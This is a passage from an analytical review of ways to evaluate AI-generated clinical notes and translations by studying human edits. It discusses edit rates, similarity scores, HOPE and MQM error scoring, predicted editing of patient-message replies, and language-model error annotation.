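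Rejecting a whole section is the largest edit a clinician can make, but the Davis vendor's formula gives no result for it, because an empty final text would mean dividing by zero. A hospital that looks only at sections with some final text could therefore see its edit rate improve because clinicians had rejected the worst drafts entirely.

Excluding empty sections may explain why two studies of Irvine's notes appear to contradict each other. In the sections that Zhou and colleagues kept, the average length rose only from 205 words in the draft to 210 in the final text. But *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* reports that everyday terms fell by 28 percent and clinical terms by 29 percent, which suggests heavy cutting. The second study does not mention excluding empty sections. It also has 6,832 sections of test results, compared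 with 2,873 in the first, although it covered one vendor rather than two. It therefore probably counted unused sections as deletions.

The deleted everyday terms were rarely replaced with medical ones. Only 1.2 percent had their clinical equivalent added to the same section.

### Hedges and loaded words

Two studies of Irvine's records looked at particular kinds of wording. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* used a list of 536 terms, such as "likely" and "maybe", to see whether editing made notes more or less certain. In the passages that clinicians rewrote, 4,803 sections had no such term before editing and at least one afterwards, and 3,135 had at least one before and none afterwards. When the researchers scored the terms for certainty, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain.

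Much of the increase in hedging terms could be because the rewritten passages were longer. Clinicians' edits raised the number of hedging terms in them from 6,990 to 10,381, but also raised their average length from 3.8 to 5.45 words per section. By those figures, the rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 hedging terms per 100 words. The list of terms also includes "or" and "if", and has 386 terms for uncertainty but only 46 for certainty, so longer text will tend to score as less certain.

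The individual replacements are better evidence of a real shift. The most common was "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. The reverse change is not among the ten most common, so it happened at most 19 times.

Adding "possibly" to a diagnosis in a draft may or may not correct an error, depending on the patient. A draft that says "pneumonia" when the doctor only suspects it could lead to the wrong treatment. But clinicians in earlier interviews also described hedging as legal protection, and a doctor who adds "possibly" for that reason is not correcting an error.

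Zhou and colleagues searched for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatising. The share of sections with at least one such term rose from 21.4 percent in the drafts to 24.0 percent in the final notes. Clinicians removed these terms 4,014 times and added them 7,253 times. Length does not explain this increase, because the number of terms rose by 16 percent and the average length by only 2 percent.

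The totals do exaggerate the problem. The most common term in the drafts was "control", which doctors use for blood pressure as well as for people. "States" and "apparently" account for 28 percent of the additions, and "the patient states" is a standard phrase in medical notes. But the pattern also holds for more clearly judgemental terms:

| Term | Times removed | Times added |
|---|---|---|
| refused | 12 | 109 |
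| morbid obesity | 10 | 100 |
| reluctant | 35 | 134 |
| alcoholic | 26 | 90 |

Clinicians also added "poor historian" 11 times. The phrase describes a patient who gives an unclear account of their illness. Some of these words may be accurate, since patients do refuse treatment. But if a draft says that a patient "preferred not to take" a drug and the doctor changes this to "refused", the draft loses points for its more neutral wording. An annotator could mark the change as harmless or even as a new error.

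The four Irvine studies that compare drafts with final notes cover much the same period and probably many of the same notes, so they are closer to one large body of evidence than to four independent confirmations.

### A pilot that used ROUGE

For *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (2026), DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues in Ontario trained a small language model to turn therapists' rough notes into full progress notes. Ten therapists tried it for three weeks and had to review every draft. Alongside human ratings, the researchers used similarity scores to compare 64 drafts with their edited versions. The average similarity was 0.71 for single words (ROUGE-1) and 0.58 for pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2).

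DiMaio and colleagues call this light editing, which seems generous, since a score of 0.71 means that nearly three words in ten differ when the two texts are equally long. They also suggest that the lower score for pairs, 0.58, may mean that therapists mostly changed word order and sentence structure. But the score for pairs would be lower anyway, because changing one word breaks two pairs. If each word had a 71 percent chance of being kept, independently of its neighbours, about 50 percent of the pairs would remain. The actual score is higher, which suggests that therapists concentrated their changes in certain passages.

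Four clinicians rated 64 unedited and 64 edited notes from the model on a scale with a maximum of 3:

| Quality | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Complete | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Concise | 2.55 | 2.57 |
| Relevant | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| Organized | 2.33 | 2.49 |

The edited notes scored higher on every quality, but only by 0.02 to 0.16 points. The fairly high similarity and the small improvement both suggest that the drafts were usable. This agreement modestly supports using similarity as a rough indicator of quality across a whole batch. DiMaio and colleagues did not test whether the drafts that needed more editing were worse. Accuracy was not one of the five qualities, so a well-written note with a false statement could have scored highly.

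The pilot also shows that an edit rate can leave out work done before the draft exists. Some therapists wrote rough notes that were almost finished progress notes. One spent 10 minutes on them, but after coaching needed only about 6.5 minutes for the whole process. A detailed rough note probably leads to a draft that needs few changes, so part of the software's similarity score is due to the therapist's work. When the researchers timed a few notes, those written with the model took an average of 9.6 minutes and those written by hand took 7.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

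### Monitoring with edit rates

Edit rates are better suited to showing that something has changed. Suppose a hospital produces as many notes as the Davis pilot, has editing data for all of them, and receives a software update from the vendor halfway through. The hospital could distinguish a rise in untouched notes from chance if their share went from 14.9 to about 16.6 percent. If physicians instead rated 356 drafts before the update and 356 after it, the share with a serious error would have to rise from 5.3 to about 9 percent for the hospital to be similarly confident. Both thresholds are somewhat too low, because notes by the same physician tend to resemble each other. The edit rate can therefore give an earlier warning, without a survey.

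A rise in untouched notes could mean better drafts or less careful reading, and the hospital would still have to find out which. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of both heavily edited and untouched notes, so that a hospital can notice early if physicians become less vigilant. When either share changes, someone could annotate a sample of drafts from before and after. If the drafts have as many errors as before but physicians edit them less, the more likely explanation is less careful reading.

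A change in who uses the software can also look like a change in the software. The lowest and highest averages among physicians at Davis were 1.9 and 69.3 percent. If those two physicians each wrote 100 notes in a month, their combined average would be 35.6 percent. If the one who edits more wrote only 50 notes the next month, the combined average would fall to 24.4 percent, an apparent improvement of nearly a third. Comparing each physician's notes with that physician's own earlier notes avoids this problem.

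A hospital can also use untouched notes to identify a few clinicians to check. At Irvine, 4 of the 207 clinicians with enough sections to analyse had left the number of medical and everyday terms unchanged in every section. Their drafts may have been excellent, or they may not have read them. Recordings of a few of their consultations would help determine which.

The simulation with planted errors showed that an untouched draft can still contain errors. At Davis, 7 or 8 of the 143 untouched notes would have contained a serious error if physicians had decided which notes to leave alone without regard to errors, and none would have if they had caught every serious error. The editing data are consistent with both possibilities.

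The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US industry group, does not include an edit rate among its recommended measures for AI scribes. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* has two measures of clinically serious errors, and both depend on professional review. The framework also recommends monitoring changes in the length of notes, but as a sign of possible problems, "not as proof that a note is better". It seems right to treat edit rates the same way.

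### Errors after signing

An error that survives editing may cause harm much later. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should follow errors beyond the signed note into later notes, referrals, orders and summaries written by other AI systems. For example, if a draft omits a patient's breathlessness and the doctor doesn't notice, the next doctor may never learn that the patient mentioned it. If a dose is wrong, someone may copy it into the next medication list.

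One proposal is to check whether the information was complete and correct when someone reused it, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected the patient's care. Later records can reveal errors that comparing the draft with the signed note would miss. For example, if a pharmacist questions a dose a week later, the hospital may learn that it was wrong in both the draft and the signed note.

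Sorin and Klang offer an argument but no data. Following errors this way would be slow, because serious errors are uncommon, many never cause harm, and a missing symptom may leave no trace in later records either. A researcher would also need the recording of the original visit to know what the note should have contained, so the work would have to start with people listening to recordings and marking errors.

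## Measures that take account of what an edit changes

A draft and its edited version show what an editor changed but not why. The editor can record the reason while making the change, or a program can try to infer it afterwards.

### Scoring errors during editing

In HOPE, a method from 2021, translators score a draft's errors as they edit it. They give each error one of eight types, such as mistranslation, terminology or style, and one of five severities, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 penalty points. A segment's score is the sum of its points. A segment that scores 1 to 4 is good enough for many purposes, and one that scores 5 or more must be fixed.

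Scarton and colleagues' mistranslated advertisement, "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!", shows how the scoring works. The translator adds the missing "not" and labels the error a "mistranslation". A severity of "critical" seems right because readers would do the opposite of what the original advises, so the segment scores 16. In the clumsy sentence about the battery, the translator might record a major grammatical error and a minor style error, for a score of 5. An edit count reverses this ranking, with 11 percent for the advertisement and 86 percent for the battery sentence.

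The result depends on the severity the translator chooses. If the translator rated the missing "not" as only "major", it would get 4 points and the sentence would pass as good enough. Another sentence with five trivial slips would get 5 points and fail.

HOPE also has an error type for necessary changes that go beyond the original, such as correcting a mistake in the original itself. An edit count treats such a correction like any other, although the draft may be a faithful translation. HOPE does not penalize harmless rewording, so translators can edit freely. Its developers object to telling translators not to over-edit, because fluent drafts can hide mistranslations and a translator who is trying to leave the text alone may not look closely enough to find them. If they are right, telling translators not to over-edit makes HTER more reliable but also causes them to miss more errors.

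The developers offer little evidence that the scores agree with human judgment. In their main pilot, they scored 111 sentences of technical marketing text that two systems had translated from English to Russian. Google Translate came out slightly ahead, which matched the evaluator's impression that it was "slightly better, but not much". This shows only that the evaluator's scores were consistent with the evaluator's own opinion.

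*Ara-HOPE* (2025), a version for translation from Arabic dialects into Modern Standard Arabic, does report agreement between annotators. Agreement on a segment's total error score was between 0.5 and 0.629 for the three systems tested, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on adaptation errors was only 0.122 to 0.28.

Editing and scoring took about four hours per 100 segments in the HOPE pilot, or 2.4 minutes each, without the second check that the developers recommend. Scarton and colleagues' translators needed about 1.5 minutes per segment for editing alone. The texts and languages differ, but scoring may well add substantial work. Translators can also use HOPE without editing anything, which makes it a simplified form of error annotation. HOPE saves work mainly because someone correcting a draft has already read it and found many of its errors.

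### Predicting the edits to a reply

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, use language models to estimate how much work clinicians would have to put into AI-drafted replies to patients. No clinician edited the drafts. The researchers compared them with replies that clinicians had written themselves, so the editing load is a prediction. (Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a physician replacing part of a draft, but the hospital network was not using the models for live messages.)

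The calculation has three steps:

1. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, a language model looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician could keep without changing the intended meaning. If there is none, the sentence counts as an addition.
3. The program removes the matching passages from the draft and counts every remaining sentence as a deletion.

Suppose the clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has ten, and two match. The clinician would have to add three sentences and delete eight. The draft covers 40 percent of the reply (recall), and 20 percent of the draft is usable (precision). The F1 score, which combines the two as BERTScore does, is 0.27.

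Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 27 percent reduction in editing, provided that additions and deletions take equal effort. The reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply, which would take 15 changes instead of 11. A clinician with no draft would only have to write five sentences. If deleting a sentence took as much effort as writing one, the draft would more than double the work. If writing took five times as much effort as deleting, the ratio that the developers of the weather program used, the draft would reduce the work by 8 percent.

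A second score measures whether the draft and the reply cover the same themes. Another language model assigns each sentence to one of eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or medical assessment. This score allows for differences in wording and detail, but it can also miss important differences in meaning. For example, "Your iron levels look normal" and "Your iron levels look low" would both be medical assessments.

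The data came from 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care staff at one US hospital system, most of which the researchers used for training. They tested drafts on 700 messages. For 300 real messages, four nurses wrote ideal replies without time pressure. Another 300 came with the replies clinicians had sent, and 100 partly synthetic messages form a public test set.

The model that looks for matching passages agreed with human labels in 96 percent of 50 test cases. The researchers labelled the cases themselves and consulted clinicians about the difficult ones. The published percentages imply that 36 of the 50 had no match, so a program that always answered "no match" would have scored 72 percent. The model recognized all the cases without a match and found at least part of the right passage in 92 percent of the others. The model that assigns themes reached an F1 score of 0.82 on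 50 sentences.

These are some of the results on the public test set:

| Source of the draft | Content score | Theme score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a description of the themes | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without the description | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Another clinician | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS, with the description | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The score for another clinician comes from 40 messages that three clinicians each answered. By this measure, a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best model's draft. A content score of 0.26 is therefore weak evidence that a draft is bad. The measure ignores differences in wording, but it still penalizes legitimate differences in what clinicians say, much as an independent reference does in translation. It probably also overestimates real editing, because people who start from a draft tend to keep acceptable text that they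 would not have written themselves.

Comparing drafts with independent replies has a clear advantage over comparing them with edited ones because it can reveal omissions that an editor might miss. Dartmouth's article describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician editing the draft might not have thought of that question, and the edited version would then give no sign that it was missing. Such omissions were common. Without special guidance, the three smaller models produced drafts that included questions about symptoms 2 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for clinicians' replies.

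A hospital can use replies that clinicians have already sent, so the comparison may need little new writing. But once clinicians start from AI drafts, they no longer write independent replies. The researchers also labelled 500 examples to train and test the matching model, and they warn that it would need more validation before use elsewhere.

### Sorting edits by purpose

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, sort edits after the editing is finished. They wanted to train language models on clinicians' corrections without teaching them to copy personal habits or invent facts. Their program gives GPT-5.5 a draft hospital summary, the edited version and the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 splits the differences into the smallest changes that each have a single purpose, and labels each change in up to three ways:

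- **Clinical or non-clinical:** whether the edit changes medical content or only matters such as formatting and wording.
- **Grounded or ungrounded:** for clinical edits, whether the earlier notes support the change.
- **Global or personal:** whether most clinicians would make the edit or it reflects someone's own preference.

The hand-coded edits from Irvine recorded only what each edit was about. GPT-5.5 also checks edits against the information that the drafting software had.

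Nurse practitioners checked the first and third labels on 25 edits, with three people checking each edit. To check the second label, the researchers compared samples of 150 edits per drafting model with clinicians' existing judgements of the facts in the summaries.

| Label | GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts | Experts agreed unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 75 to 80% | 63 to 65% |
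| Global or personal | 52% | 64% |

GPT-5.5 identified personal edits about as accurately as chance in a sample that was split almost evenly. The study's estimate of how much editing reflects preference therefore deserves little confidence, because it relies on GPT-5.5's labels. The model labelled 29 to 33 percent of all the edits as personal, depending on which model had written the draft.

The edits to the hospital summaries were also simulated. GPT-5.5 rewrote each draft to match the content and style of a clinician's summary of the same hospital stay. The nurse practitioners checked 25 of the simulated edits and considered all of them reasonable, but this doesn't show that clinicians would make the same edits in the same proportions.

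If the labels are roughly right, excluding style changes would leave most of the personal edits. Only about 11 percent of edits were non-clinical, so most of the personal ones must have changed medical content, for example by cutting a detail another clinician would have kept.

The researchers also applied the labels to real edits in 30,000 notes from a commercial AI scribe. GPT-5.5 flagged 57 percent of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes and judged that 80 percent were true cases, which gives an estimate of about 46 percent. With only 20 notes checked, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 33 to 52 percent. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes that GPT-5.5 did not flag. Even so, a similarity score apparently often penalizes drafts for lacking information that the software never received.

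Before calculating similarity, a hospital could undo edits that add information received after the visit. Suppose a doctor makes 40 word edits in a note that ends up 200 words long, and 15 of them add a test result that arrived after the visit. The percentage retained is 80 with those 15 edits and roughly 87 without them.

Jeong and colleagues undid ungrounded edits before training, though they did not propose such a score. Their results suggest that the "ungrounded" label is useful. One model, Qwen 2.5, scored 3.39 out of 5 for accuracy before training. Training on all the edits lowered this to 1.94, whereas training without the ungrounded ones lowered it only to 3.32. This is better evidence for removing ungrounded edits than for removing personal ones.

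Sorting edits cannot reveal an error that the editor left in place. Finding those requires something that reads the whole draft.

### Language models that mark the errors

A language model can annotate errors in an unedited draft, as a human would. Almaghout and colleagues measured how well four models agreed with people about where the errors were and how serious they were. The figures below are F1 scores for marking overlapping passages. A score of 1 would mean that every mark had a counterpart. For major and minor errors, the severity also had to match.

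| Type of error | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Major, full MQM | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor, full MQM | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Major, error span annotation | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| Minor, error span annotation | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Missing text, error span annotation | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.15 |

With full MQM, the better models came close to human agreement on major errors but did far worse on minor ones. This is encouraging for someone who mainly wants to find dangerous mistakes, because a missed minor error usually matters little. Missing minor errors is a bigger problem when comparing excellent systems, which may differ only in those errors. With error span annotation, which covered many more languages, the models fell further short of human agreement on major errors.

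These figures understate what language models can do. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and Almaghout and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in two of them and set it to low in a third. They also had to repair the output, because at least 80 percent of the error positions the models gave did not match the words the models quoted.

Almaghout and colleagues report that in WMT's 2025 contest for evaluation programs, those built on language models were best at ranking whole systems, but measures of similarity in wording or meaning did better on single segments. The similarity measures used independent references, so the contest did not test similarity to edited versions.

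Human edits can also contain information that a model's annotations lack. For example, most of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in the wrong variety of Arabic. People scored these as zero, but the models gave them high scores because they were accurate. A translator who had to deliver Egyptian Arabic would have rewritten them, and the edit distance would have revealed the problem.

In medicine, the editor may know things that aren't in any recording, such as the hand surgeon's finger measurements. But a model can check sentences that the doctor left unchanged, where edits provide no evidence of errors. Edits and model annotations are therefore more useful together. A direct test would be to have experts annotate a sample of notes, predict their error marks from a model's annotations alone, and see how much the predictions improve when the edits are added.

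People can also work from a model's annotations. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators who started from AI suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without suggestions, and the cost fell by 24 percent. Some of the extra marks may be errors that people would otherwise have missed. Others may be false alarms that the annotators accepted, just as editors accept doubtful wording in a draft.

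### The cost of checking the judgement

An edit count is crude, but anyone can recalculate it and get the same number. A measure that weighs what an edit changes depends on a person's or a model's judgement, so it can give a different result when that judgement changes.

The choice of penalties alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one translation system makes a single critical error in 100 segments and another makes ten minor ones. The second system ranks higher under HOPE, which gives them 16 and 10 penalty points, but lower with the MQM weights of 5 and 1, which give them 5 and 10. Neither set of weights is correct for every purpose.

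*TermJudge* (2026) tested how much the choice of penalties matters for a program that uses a language model to judge how translations handle technical terms. Raising the penalty for faulty grammar around a term lowered the program's accuracy at comparing systems from 0.833 to 0.774, while two other penalties had no measurable effect. Within one group of 64 sets of penalties, accuracy stayed between 0.846 and 0.871. Many different weights can therefore work about equally well, but developers need a trusted set of judgements to find out which weights matter.

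A language model's instructions can matter even more. In Fox and colleagues' review of clinical notes, lenient instructions led the same models to confirm over eight times as many possible errors as strict ones did. A vendor could change its scores by revising its instructions or switching to a new model, even if the drafts stayed the same.

Checking such a measure takes expert time. Jeong and colleagues' nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements about whether edits were clinical and whether they were personal, an average of 18 minutes per judgement. Accuracy for clinical edits was 75 percent, but with so few edits the true figure could be anywhere from about 55 to 88 percent. Estimating it to within 5 points either way would take about 290 edits, or roughly 260 hours of work if three experts judged each edit.

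In that time, clinicians working at the pace of those in the study by Moramarco and colleagues could listen to about 1,100 consultations, correct one note from each and list its errors. Validating an automatic measure could be worthwhile for a hospital that wants to score hundreds of thousands of notes. A hospital that only needs to choose between two products would do better to have clinicians annotate the drafts.
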